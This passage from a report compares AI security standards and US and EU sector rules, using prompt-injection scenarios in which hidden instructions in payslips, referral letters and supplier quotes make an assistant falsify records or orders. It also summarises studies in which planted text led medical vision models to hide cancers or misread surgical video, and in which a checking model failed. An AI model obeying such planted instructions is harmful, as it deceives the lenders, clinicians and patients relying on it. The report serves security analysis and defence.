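Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that general standards are not enough on their own. They use "robustness" to mean resistance to both accidents and attacks. In their view, the word means little until someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and against which changes. Both depend on the system's use, its data and the type of model.

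Their main example compares two studies of neural networks that analyse medical images. In one, researchers tested a kidney-cancer model with six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis model on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American X-rays to see whether it worked for a different population. The tests had little in common, although both models detect disease in images.

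Tamponi and colleagues propose layered standards. Horizontal standards would set shared principles and vocabulary, and domain-specific standards would build on them by listing the relevant threats and suitable tests. The standards bodies would also run a repository of good practice, where providers could suggest new methods before the next official revision. They expect this shared base to keep standards coherent across domains rather than fragmented.

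The draft came later, and it is the kind of general standard that Tamponi and colleagues criticise. DIN describes it as "not specific to any particular sector". But its procedure does take context into account, with clauses on a system's operational setting and on identifying relevant attacks. This partly answers their criticism, as long as the acceptance criteria are firm. If providers can set their own criteria and also justify alternative measures, the draft will leave much of the room for arbitrary choices that worries Tamponi and colleagues.

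Their example supports standards by sector less than it appears to, because both models belong to health care and a single health standard would still have to cover very different tests. The comparison also reflects what two research teams chose to study, and the models may face other problems. Someone could tamper with a chest X-ray, and a kidney-cancer model could be used on an unfamiliar population. A hospital tool that summarises letters from outsiders may have more in common with the bank's payslip assistant than with either model.

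Lawmakers have since adopted part of the layered approach. Under the 2026 regulation, the Commission must ask the standards bodies for standards that help makers comply with both the AI Act and EU product law, building on the harmonised standards for each. This requirement covers medical devices but not credit scoring, which is a listed use, not a regulated product. Software that reads medical scans may therefore get a more specific standard on top of prEN 18282, but no one has to write one for the bank's scoring model.

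## What do voluntary standards ask for, and what do they leave out?

Unlike prEN 18282, most AI security standards are not expected to be cited in law, and organisations can follow, adapt or ignore them. The main ones come from NIST, the British government, the European telecoms standards body ETSI, and ISO and the IEC, two international bodies that publish joint standards on computing. They cover all sectors, so a bank, a hospital and a drone maker could work from the same text.

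None of these documents sets a pass mark. They differ in which attacks they name, whether they describe a test and whether anyone outside the organisation checks.

### NIST's risk framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides the work into four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (work out what the system does and what could go wrong), measure (test it) and manage (deal with the results). The functions contain 72 outcomes, one of which is that the organisation evaluates and documents the system's security and resilience. The accompanying text lists adversarial examples, data poisoning and the theft of models or training data as common concerns. NIST added prompt injection in July 2024, in a supplement on generative AI.

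The Playbook that accompanies NIST's framework suggests attacking the system in red-team exercises, but doesn't specify how skilled the testers should be or how many attacks they should try. NIST also lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. A hospital achieves the framework's testing outcome whether it tries five prompt injections on its note-taking tool or 5,000, as long as it records the results. The US Treasury's framework adapts the same structure for financial firms.

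On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for comment, the SI (Super Intelligence) Risk Management Framework 2.0. Its emblem still shows the four functions, so the basic structure seems likely to survive.

### Turning outcomes into controls

NIST's control overlays are more concrete. NIST builds them by selecting and adapting the controls that matter for AI from SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use for their computer systems. In January, NIST (2026) issued an outline for five planned volumes: a description of the method, and overlays for predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and agents.

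The overlay for predictive AI includes a system that scores job applicants' CVs, which is a good test case because anyone can submit a CV. An applicant might add invisible keywords to raise the score. The proposed controls include checking inputs, limiting who can change the model and penetration testing. They also include restricting inputs to trusted sources, which an employer can hardly do when CVs come from strangers.

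NIST plans to link each control to numbered attacks in its taxonomy, so that a company can see which attacks the control is meant to stop. The outline uses the 2025 edition of the taxonomy, but in November 2026 Vassilev and colleagues published a draft successor, open for comment until 18 December. According to NIST (2026), the new draft focuses on attacks on agents and gives them their own index.

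The overlays could eventually specify how thoroughly to test. Many controls in the catalogue contain blanks, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities, and an overlay can recommend values for them. NIST could suggest a minimum number of attack attempts this way. But of the 11 sample controls in the outline's summary table, NIST marked only vulnerability scanning for a recommended value. For the other ten, it planned only to add explanation. It did not change the wording of any requirement.

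The outline also assumes that the organisation already has the catalogue's "moderate" set of controls. This is reasonable for a federal agency, but a small clinic that buys one AI tool may have few of those controls.

NIST planned to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027, resources permitting. In December, NIST's project page listed nothing newer than the January outline. The overlays will be optional, and NIST tells organisations that they may borrow "as many – or as few – suggestions" as suit them.

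The third NIST document is *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). It may suit a security team that already uses NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, because the team can add AI to its existing plan. But that framework consists of outcomes, such as detecting an intrusion or recovering from one, and like the risk framework it leaves the choice of test open. The profile is still a preliminary draft, and comments on it closed on 30 January 2026. NIST held a workshop on the draft that month. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues) reports that participants raised the need for a consistent taxonomy and for a profile that stays stable over time. These two wishes may conflict, since NIST revises its list of attacks as new ones appear.

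### The British code that became a European standard

The UK government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. The code's 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification within about three months, and in January 2026 announced EN 304 223, a full European Standard based on it. The EU has not made EN 304 223 a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

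The code lists data poisoning, indirect prompt injection, membership inference and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers. It is stricter about testing than the NIST framework. It requires ("shall") developers to test every system before release, and the organisations that run the systems to test them before use. It only recommends ("should") using independent testers and having developers share their findings with those organisations.

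A company can therefore meet the testing requirement with its own staff and a short list of old attacks. But the code does call for developers to treat a major update as a new version and test it again, a step that the FDA's cybersecurity guidance largely omits. A maker that retrained its scan reader, for example, could not simply rely on last year's results.

### The ISO standards

ISO and the IEC have published separate documents on managing AI and on measuring the robustness of models. ISO/IEC 42001 (December 2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to control its AI. An annex lists 38 controls. The guidance on these controls mentions data poisoning, model theft and model inversion, but the organisation decides how to test for these attacks. It can hire an outside body to certify the management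 system.

ISO/IEC 27090 will give guidance on threats specific to AI and on how to detect and reduce them. National standards bodies were considering a draft in 2025. The standard won't set requirements, so a company won't be able to get a certificate for meeting it.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series comes closest to a test method. *Review of EU and international standards* (Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues, 2026) describes its first two parts as directly applicable to assessing neural networks in safety-critical systems. Part 1 (2021) surveys the available methods, and Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods, which prove that a property holds for every input in a defined range.

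Suppose a simple fraud model flags a payment when 3a − 2b is above zero, where a and b are two measurements of the payment. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.4, the score is 0.7, so the model flags it. A thief who can shift each measurement by at most 0.1 can lower the score only to 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the model will still flag the payment. If the thief can shift each by 0.2, the score can fall to −0.3 and the payment gets through.

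Software has to carry such limits through the many layers of a real network, and they usually become less exact as it does so. A failed proof therefore doesn't mean that an attack exists. Part 2 also lets the user choose the range, so a company could prove that its model resists changes too small to be useful to an attacker. And the method doesn't suit language models, whose inputs have no such range.

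| Document | Latest stage | Attacks named | Test | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST risk framework | Final 2023, draft successor December 2026 | Adversarial examples, poisoning, theft of models and data | Method left open | None |
| NIST overlays | Outline, January 2026 | Controls linked to NIST's taxonomy | Penetration testing proposed | None |
| NIST cybersecurity profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Attacks on AI are one of three subjects | Method left open | None |
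| UK code and EN 304 223 | Code 2025, European Standard 2026 | Poisoning, prompt injection, membership inference, model inversion | Required before release, method left open | Independent testers recommended |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Final, 2023 | Poisoning, model theft, model inversion | Method left open | Optional certificate for the process |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Draft in 2025 | Threats specific to AI | Guidance only | None |
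| ISO/IEC 24029 | Part 1 in 2021, part 2 in 2023 | Changes to inputs within a chosen range | Formal proof, among other methods | None |

### A certified process and a tested system

Of the documents in the table, ISO/IEC 42001 is the one for which a company is most likely to advertise a certificate, and buyers can easily misread it. Before granting a certificate, auditors examine records and interview staff to check whether the company runs its AI as the standard requires, but they don't normally test the AI by attacking it.

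Suppose a company sells lenders an assistant that reads payslips, and its policy requires a yearly test for prompt injection. Each year its staff try the same 40 published injections, the assistant resists them all, and a manager reviews and signs the report. An auditor can confirm that the company assessed the risk, followed its policy and kept records, and can properly grant the certificate. A lender then hires testers who may revise each attack when it fails, and they get the assistant to accept a false income in 30 of 100 scenarios. If the lender's contract allows only two, the company fails the lender's requirement even though it is certified.

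Conversely, a small start-up might build an assistant that resists nearly every attack and still be refused a certificate because nobody wrote down who was responsible for what.

A process certificate is still useful, because a test result applies only to the version tested. If the supplier later replaces the underlying model, a good process should trigger a new test. NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI and supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI security. Lenders would do best to ask for both the certificate and recent test results, and to check that the certificate covers the product they are buying, since a company can limit what a certificate covers.

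### An attempt to score the gaps

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) measured the weaknesses of three documents: NIST's risk framework; a toolkit on AI and data protection from the ICO, the UK's privacy regulator; and ALTAI, a checklist for trustworthy AI that an EU expert group produced in 2020. It did not examine the overlays, the UK code or any ISO standard.

Five researchers read each document line by line and recorded a "concern" wherever following the text as written could weaken security. They found 136 concerns, rated each for likelihood (1 to 5) and severity (1 to 4), and combined the two ratings into a risk score of up to 20. The study's main figure, the "compliance-security gap", is the share of concerns rated high or extremely high.

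| Document | Concerns | Average risk score | Published gap | Gap worked out from the study's own counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST risk framework | 78 | 10.54 | 69.23% | 49 of 78, or 62.8% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 9.21 | 75.00% | 17 of 28, or 60.7% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 10.10 | 80.00% | 19 of 30, or 63.3% |

The last two columns should match but don't, possibly because the researchers used different cut-offs for the counts and the percentages. The three documents have almost equal counts, so the published ranking means little. The paper has other inconsistencies. Its discussion section puts NIST's gap at 56.41%, and one of its tables swaps the totals for NIST and ALTAI.

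The measure also covers less than its name suggests. The abstract describes NIST's figure as the share of identified risks left unaddressed, but the denominator is the researchers' own list of faults, which leaves out the risks that a document handles well. If they had recorded 30 more trivial faults in the NIST framework, its gap would have shrunk even though the framework was no safer.

The researchers acknowledge that the ratings depend heavily on judgement. They agreed closely on what counted as a concern, with scores of 0.84 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but people with similar training can agree and still be wrong about how likely an attack is. Four outside experts reviewed only some of the concerns, mostly the most serious ones. Some of the examples, such as a fatal accident involving an Uber self-driving car, have little to do with attackers. The researchers also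 point out that the ICO toolkit and ALTAI were never meant as security standards.

The researchers' examples of loose wording are more convincing than their percentages. Of the 78 concerns about NIST's framework, the largest group, 32, involved processes without enough detail to follow, and another 20 involved vague terms. For instance, the framework doesn't define "acceptable limits", so two hospitals could set very different limits and both claim to follow it.

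### How a voluntary standard gains force

Contracts are the most direct way to make a voluntary standard binding. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* says the Pentagon has often made NIST's cybersecurity standards mandatory for its suppliers. The firm expects the department to consider NIST's AI documents, including the profile, when it writes the AI security framework that Congress ordered. A hospital that writes EN 304 223 into a purchase contract should add the number of attempts and the pass mark, because the standard doesn't specify them.

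Examiners can give weight to a voluntary standard without adopting it. The OCC's framework for bank examiners (2026) groups testing, documentation, vendor risk and internal audit under "assurance", meaning evidence that a bank's controls keep working. A bank that has followed a NIST document has organized records to show examiners, while one that has followed no standard must justify its methods from scratch. Even when a bank has followed a standard, examiners can still ask what happened when someone attacked the system.

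Some laws reward the use of voluntary standards. Under a Texas law on AI that took effect in January 2026, a company has a defence if it discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI supplement or a similar recognised framework. It also has a defence if it discovers the violation through adversarial testing. The law mainly prohibits certain harmful uses of AI and doesn't require robustness, but it gives companies a reason to test and to keep the results.

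Insurers can turn a standard into a question on an application form. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy, saying the company had overstated its use of multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The two sides then agreed to cancel the policy. If an insurer asks whether an applicant tests its AI against a named standard, an applicant that carelessly answers "yes" could lose its policy too. The answer is also hard to verify when the standard accepts almost any test.

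Finally, a court may use a standard to decide what reasonable care required. Crowell & Moring suggests that NIST's voluntary profile could become a benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs. A company that ignored the profile would then have to explain why.

Following common practice may not be enough, though. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. In a later case, the same judge, Learned Hand, reasoned that a precaution is due if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose $40,000 of attack testing would cut the yearly chance of a $5 million fraud from 3% to 1%. The expected saving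 is $100,000 a year, more than the testing would cost, so a bank that skipped it might struggle to defend itself by pointing out that NIST never specified it.

### Fast to write, easy to satisfy

The best argument for voluntary standards is that their publishers can act quickly. ETSI took about three months to turn the British code into a specification, while the Pentagon's next contract rule on AI may take years. NIST began revising its taxonomy to cover agents without waiting for a legislature. But this speed isn't guaranteed. NIST missed its own date for the first drafts of the overlays and has made the final versions conditional on resources.

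Voluntary standards work also brings in people who understand the attacks. The new taxonomy draft has contributors from NIST, Northeastern University, the UK AI Security Institute and the voice-AI company ElevenLabs. Companies may be more candid about weaknesses when the standard won't be legally binding. They may also push for requirements that their products already meet.

The obvious weakness of voluntary standards is uptake. A supplier that expects to do badly in a test has the least reason to volunteer for one, and a small hospital may not know which standard to ask for. Mavroyiannos and colleagues began with 886 published and draft standards from five committees, kept 47 for closer consideration after screening, and chose two for detailed study. They were selecting for one research project, but few hospitals could spare the staff for even part of such a search. Elad Schulman, whose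 company Lasso Security sells AI protection, complains in SC Media's *Why existing AI security standards fall short* that existing frameworks differ even in how they define AI. A supplier with a choice of definitions and controls can pick the combination that requires the least work.

Loose wording is the harder problem, because it remains even if everyone adopts the same standard. Some of it is justified, since no single number of attack attempts suits both a drone and a chatbot. But a standard could leave the number open and still require testers to know the defences, revise failed attacks and report how many attempts they made. When Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 experts and officials to rank priorities for AI security, specifications for rigorous red-teaming came second for cost-effectiveness, and protocols for auditing AI companies and systems came seventh for importance. Some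 of the researchers have a commercial interest in both, but the table above supports both priorities. Only the ISO/IEC 24029 series describes a test in any detail, and its most exact method doesn't work for the language models that banks and hospitals are now buying.

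## How differently is the same AI system protected in a bank, a hospital and a defence contractor?

Suppose a software company sells an assistant built on a commercial language model. The assistant reads incoming documents and can act on them, for example by changing a record or placing an order. Five US organisations buy it:

- A bank with $200 billion in assets uses it to read loan applicants' payslips and enter their incomes in the loan system.
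- A bank with $5 billion in assets uses it in the same way.
- A hospital uses it to read referral letters and draft clinical notes, which keeps it outside medical device law.
- A device maker builds it into a newly authorised product that reads referral letters and decides whose scans a radiologist should see first.
- A defence contractor uses it to read suppliers' quotes and order parts, on a network that also holds controlled engineering drawings.

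An attacker then hides an instruction to the model in a document. In the payslip, the instruction is to mark a false income as verified. In one referral letter it is to write "no known allergies", and in another it is to treat an urgent patient as routine. In the quote, it is to order from the attacker's company.

In the table, "inferred" marks a duty that follows from a general security or safety law that does not mention prompt injection.

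| User | Does a binding rule require a test for this attack? | Who sees the results? | Does the supplier owe the user evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, $200 billion | No explicit duty. Inferred: test the controls that protect customer information | The bank, and examiners if they ask | No test results. Inferred: assurance about customer data the supplier can access |
| Bank, $5 billion | Same | Same | Same |
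| Hospital | No explicit duty. Inferred: analyse risks to patient data and evaluate security periodically | The hospital, and the health department if it investigates | No test results, but it must report security incidents if it holds patient data |
| Device maker | No explicit duty. Inferred: show "reasonable assurance" of security, in practice with penetration tests | FDA reviewers, before sale | No direct duty. Inferred: the maker must check its suppliers under device quality rules |
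| Defence contractor | No explicit duty. Inferred: periodically assess the controls that protect sensitive information | The contractor. The Pentagon usually gets a compliance statement | No test results. A cloud supplier that holds the drawings must meet a federal security baseline |

### Why the two banks have the same duties

SR 26-2, the US guidance on model risk, excludes generative AI at banks of every size, so its $30 billion threshold does not impose stricter demands on this assistant at the larger bank.

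Both banks must still test the controls that protect customer information. According to the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidelines Establishing Information Security Standards*, a compliance guide last updated in 2013, people who do not run the bank's security programme must perform or review the tests. Regulators expect the frequency of testing to reflect how quickly threats change. The bank's risk assessment has to consider how its own systems are set up, so a generic list of common vulnerabilities is not adequate.

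A bank that connects a language model to customer records should therefore find out whether a document can make the model disclose or alter them. This reasoning applies less strongly to the false payslip, because the guide defines a customer as someone who has obtained a financial product and has a continuing relationship with the bank, so a loan applicant may not be one yet. The false income also harms the bank itself and may not affect anyone else's records.

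The larger bank will probably face more questions from its supervisors. Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, wants oversight of cyber risk to vary with a bank's size and complexity. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three top US regulators are asking banks about their use of advanced models, including whether the banks can control increasingly autonomous systems.

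### Why the device maker faces more scrutiny than the hospital

The hospital's note-taking tool and the device maker's product could run in the same building and read the same letters. But FDA reviewers could refuse to authorise the maker's product if its security evidence were inadequate, while nobody outside the hospital has to see any test of the note-taking tool.

The proposed update to the HIPAA Security Rule would narrow this difference. Hospitals would have to run yearly penetration tests and, at least once a year, get written verification that suppliers holding patient data use certain technical safeguards. But *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026) reports that the government has reclassified the update, previously targeted for May 2026, as a "long-term action". Even under the update, a supplier could truthfully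 verify safeguards such as encryption without having tested its model against hidden instructions.

### Why the defence contractor's row is so weak

The contractor may face the most capable attackers of the five, but section 1513 of the 2026 US defence act does not cover its assistant because the Pentagon never acquired it. If the contractor supplied the same assistant to the Navy, it would eventually have to follow the security framework that the Pentagon has not yet published.

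The U.S. Congress requires that framework to include continuous monitoring, incident reporting procedures, timelines, funding needs and metrics for progress. Until the framework is in place, the contractor's duties come mainly from contract terms that protect sensitive information. The contractor therefore has good reason to test whether a quote can make the assistant send out drawings, but much less reason to test whether a quote can make the assistant buy the wrong parts.

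### What the supplier must hand over

None of the five users has a legal right to see how often the supplier's model obeyed hidden instructions in tests. The banks come closest, because they must require suppliers with access to customer information to protect it, and must monitor those suppliers where the bank's own risk assessment calls for it. The Federal Reserve guide lets banks rely on audits or summaries of test results, which suppliers may partly redact if enough remains for an accurate review. These duties do not apply if the larger bank runs the model on its own servers and the supplier never has access to customer information.

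The device maker has more bargaining power than the hospital, because it can tell the supplier that the product will not reach the market without evidence for the FDA. That pressure is commercial, so a large AI company may be able to ignore it.

A bank in Frankfurt would be in a stronger position than either US bank. Under the EU's DORA, its contract with a technology supplier that supports a critical function must include audit rights, and the supplier must cooperate in threat-led penetration tests. *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, May 2026) also contrasts the European Central Bank's action on AI and cyber risk with the lack of formal expectations from US regulators.

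### Which incidents have to be reported?

Suppose the assistant follows the hidden instruction once, staff discover it later, and no confidential data leaves the organisation. The next table shows whether anyone would have to report this under the main US and EU rules.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Injection without a data breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banks | Actual harm to a system or its information, plus material disruption that has happened or is reasonably likely | 36 hours after the bank determines this | Usually no |
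| US health data | Unauthorised acquisition, access, use or disclosure of unsecured patient information | 60 days after discovery at most. For fewer than 500 people, the report to the government can wait until 60 days after the end of the year | Usually no |
| US medical devices | Possible role in a death or serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed to protect public health | Yes, if a repeat could seriously harm a patient |
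| US defence contractors | Actual or potential adverse effect on a system that holds covered defence information, or on the information | 72 hours after discovery | Probably yes |
| EU financial firms (DORA) | Effect on critical services, plus malicious access that could cause data losses or at least two other thresholds | 4 hours after classification as major and 24 hours after awareness at most, with follow-up reports | Depends on the scale and on what counts as access |
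| EU high-risk AI (AI Act) | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Only if it leads to one of these harms |
| US critical infrastructure (CIRCIA, pending) | A substantial cyber incident, under the 2024 proposal | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom payment | Probably not for a single document |

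#### Banks

The 36-hour rule has two thresholds. Under the OCC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification* (2023), the incident must cause actual harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. It must also materially disrupt or degrade the bank's operations, or be reasonably likely to. A false income in the loan file damages the integrity of information, so it may meet the first threshold. One bad loan does not materially disrupt a bank with $5 billion in assets, let alone one with $200 billion. The incident might meet the second threshold if the bank had to switch the assistant off and could not process loans for a week.

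The rule has no minimum size, and the OCC (2021) confirmed that it covers community banks. If the supplier counts as a bank service provider, it must also alert affected banks when an incident materially disrupts or degrades its service for at least four hours. A model that occasionally follows a hidden instruction but otherwise runs normally may never meet that threshold.

The bank would probably still have to report the payslip as a suspected crime. US banks generally have 30 days to file a suspicious activity report about a fraud of $5,000 or more if they can identify a suspect. The report goes to the Treasury's financial-crime unit, which looks for fraudsters and does not supervise the security of language models.

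#### Hospitals and device makers

The law on health data separates a "breach" from a "security incident". According to the law firm Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, a breach involves unauthorised acquisition, access, use or disclosure of patient information. The US health department, HHS, explains that a security incident also includes unauthorised modification of information and interference with a system's operations, and that unsuccessful attempts count too.

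The false "no known allergies" entry modifies a record, so it is probably a security incident. A supplier that holds the hospital's patient data and notices the attack must tell the hospital. But the hospital does not have to tell HHS unless there was also a breach. If there was, HHS's *Breach Notification Rule* gives the hospital at most 60 days to notify patients, and the eCFR's *Notification to the Secretary* requires it to notify HHS at the same time if 500 or more people are affected.

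The device maker must instead consider whether the failure could seriously hurt someone. If its product follows a hidden instruction and puts a patient with a suspected brain bleed at the back of the queue, the product has arguably malfunctioned. The maker would have to report this to the FDA if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury, even if a radiologist caught the mistake. The FDA's draft AI guidance doesn't cover such reporting and refers makers to the agency's general reporting rules, so makers must decide whether following a hidden instruction counts as a malfunction.

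A near miss in the device may require a federal report, while an error in an allergy note may not, even if it kills a patient. Some states require hospitals to report deaths from medication errors, but such a report might not mention that an attacker caused the error.

#### Defence contractors

The standard Pentagon contract clause has the broadest reporting trigger of the rules in force. It applies when an action taken through a computer network has an "actual or potentially adverse effect" on a system that holds covered information. The contractor's purchasing assistant runs on such a system, so the contractor would probably have to report an emailed quote that makes the assistant place a false order. If the assistant ran on a separate network with no covered information, the contractor would have nothing to report under this clause.

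A similar rule proposed for civilian contractors has a narrower trigger. It would require reports within 72 hours of discovering unauthorised access to sensitive data, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* (Starks, 2026). The false order involves no such access, so a company that works for both the Navy and a civilian agency might have to report this type of attack only to the Navy.

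#### The two EU laws

Under DORA, an EU bank has to decide whether an incident is major. A fraudulent €400,000 loan would probably exceed the €100,000 threshold for losses, but the incident would normally have to meet a second threshold too, such as affecting two member states. The bank could also classify the incident as major without a second threshold by treating the injection as malicious, unauthorised access that could cause data losses, which under DORA include damage to the data's integrity. Two banks could reasonably disagree about whether a customer who uploads a doctored payslip has gained "access".

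The AI Act places the duty to report mainly on the provider and focuses on serious harm. A wrongly approved loan may not count as serious harm, but an injection that made a credit-scoring system reject applicants because of their ethnicity probably would. For medical devices, which have their own EU incident reports, the Act requires a further report only for breaches of fundamental-rights law. These duties will have no practical effect until the Act's high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

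#### CIRCIA

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) could become the first US reporting rule to cover all five users. The 2024 proposal by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, covers banks, hospitals with at least 100 beds, makers of medium- and high-risk medical devices, and contractors that already report to the Pentagon. The final version may cover fewer organisations because many commenters asked for a narrower scope.

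CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing the rule. It sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross says "a lot of attention" has gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements (*White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, Federal News Network, 2026).

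For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, though others may do so voluntarily. In November CISA introduced a more detailed form, which asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider. None of these categories is specific to AI, so even if the hospital filed a report, CISA might struggle to count the incident alongside other prompt injections.

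#### A shorter deadline can mean a later report

The reporting deadlines are hard to compare because they start at different moments. The law firm Cooley argues that a bank's 36 hours do not begin until it has confirmed both actual harm and material disruption, so time spent investigating often does not count. Suppose the larger bank and the defence contractor each discover an attack at 9 a.m. on a Monday, and the bank needs ten days to confirm that the disruption is material. The contractor must report by Thursday morning. The bank's report is due eight and a half days after the contractor's, even though the bank is allowed half as many hours.

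### Six kinds of gap, and which ones the stakes justify

The FDA regulates the device maker's product but not the hospital's note-taking assistant. Different stakes partly justify this, because the product decides the order in which patients get attention, while a doctor can check a draft note. That justification fails if the hospital lets the assistant update records without review. In defence, whether the rules apply depends on who acquired the software, which is also hard to justify because the same assistant on the contractor's network can reach the same drawings in either case.

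A large bank can do more damage to the financial system, so it is reasonable to expect it to test more thoroughly. But a small bank's customers are no less exposed, and the same loss hurts the bank more. A $400,000 loss is forty times larger relative to $5 billion in assets than to $200 billion. A size threshold can therefore justify requiring less testing of a small bank, but not exempting it from testing altogether.

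The FDA checks a device before sale, while bank examiners usually look at a system already in use. That difference makes sense because a medical device's mistake can kill someone, whereas a bank can often correct a false record and recover some of the money. Slow rule-making and disputes over cost, not the stakes, explain why the hospital must wait until at least July 2027 for stronger security rules and why Congress set no deadline for the Pentagon's framework.

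**Named threats.** Congress named prompt injection in its instructions for the Pentagon's AI policy, but the FDA's draft list for medical devices omits it, and the health data rules don't list any attacks on AI. Sectors can reasonably emphasise different attacks, since trucks painted to fool image recognition are a greater threat to a drone than to a loan office. But all five users here have a model that reads strangers' documents, so differences in their stakes don't justify naming prompt injection for some and omitting it for others.

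Military secrecy is a good reason not to publish some test results. Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, reports that US bank regulators have promised to tell banks within 72 hours about breaches of the regulators' own systems, but only in a memo that nobody can enforce. A bank may therefore also hesitate to hand over a detailed list of its weaknesses. These are reasons to control who sees test results, but they do not explain why a hospital that depends on the assistant has no right to see any.

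A failure at a bank can spread through payment systems within hours, which justifies a shorter reporting deadline than the one for telling hospital patients about a data breach. The exact deadlines are more arbitrary. An industry source told Starks that 72 hours is "largely a policy decision", and the Aerospace Industries Association asked for 30 days instead. The rules on what must be reported are harder to justify than the deadlines. The hospital must report when an attacker reads an allergy record without permission, but may have no federal duty to report when an attacker uses the AI assistant to falsify one.

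## What evidence is there that protection differs between sectors?

A bank and a hospital can follow different rules and still have AI systems that are equally easy to attack, because either may do more than the law requires or comply on paper and change little in practice. To show that protection differs, researchers would need to attack comparable AI systems in several sectors, or at least obtain reliable records of how organisations test their systems and how often attacks succeed.

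The published evidence shows that people can fool medical, financial and military AI, but not which sector protects its AI best. Most experimenters attacked models in a laboratory, without the safeguards that a hospital, bank or army might add. Surveys and interviews cover real organisations, but they record only what people say about security. An incident such as the Binance theft of October 2026 shows how one victim's defences failed, but does not show how sectors compare.

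### Medical images and surgical video

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested four commercial models that accept both images and text. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, tissue slides and skin photographs. In 594 attacks, they added an instruction to describe the organ but say it looked healthy, placing it in the text, in the image itself or in the preceding image. Such an attack requires the ability to alter the model's input, but no knowledge of its inner workings.

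| Model | Cancers missed without attack | Cancers missed under attack | Published attack success rate | Rise in misses as a share of cancers the model would have found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% | 86% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% | 86% |

The published success rate is roughly the rise in missed cancers, which makes models that already perform badly look more resistant. Reka Core missed 41% of the cancers before any attack, so an attacker could hide at most the other 59%. The last column, calculated from the study's figures, corrects for this. Claude 3 Opus looks more resistant than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the published measure but less resistant on the corrected one.

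Clusmann and colleagues also tried having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer for signs of manipulation, but this didn't help three of the four models. *Coupled or Independent?* (2026), a study of medical AI agents, points out that such a supervisor processes the same image, so it is also exposed to the hidden text. Clusmann's team also tried telling the models to behave ethically, which reduced successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but did not protect the other three.

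Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, extended this work to video. They tested four models on 100 clips and eight tasks, such as spotting bleeding, polyps or a surgical sponge. Their attacker alters the video or the text on its way to the model, much like the attacker on the hospital network in the FDA's guidance. When false text stayed on screen throughout a clip, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, fell from 80% to 50%, and that of Qwen 2.5-VL fell from 70% to 16%. Text that appeared only briefly at the start did less damage, reducing Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy to 71%.

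The attacks could also create false alarms. On ten clips without bleeding, a caption claiming that bleeding was present reduced Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 70% to 3%. Disguising the text as routine device information, which a surgeon would be less likely to notice, made the attack less effective against three of the four models, but it still caused errors.

Neither team attacked a working hospital system. Both tested general-purpose models, not authorised medical devices, and newer models have since replaced all the ones they tested. A hospital might also add signed images, access controls or a doctor's review. *When Background Matters* (2026) includes examples with a somewhat newer model, GPT-5, in which altered inputs kept the type of scan recognisable but led to a wrong diagnosis. These examples show that an attack is possible, but not how often it works.

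### Poisoned medical knowledge

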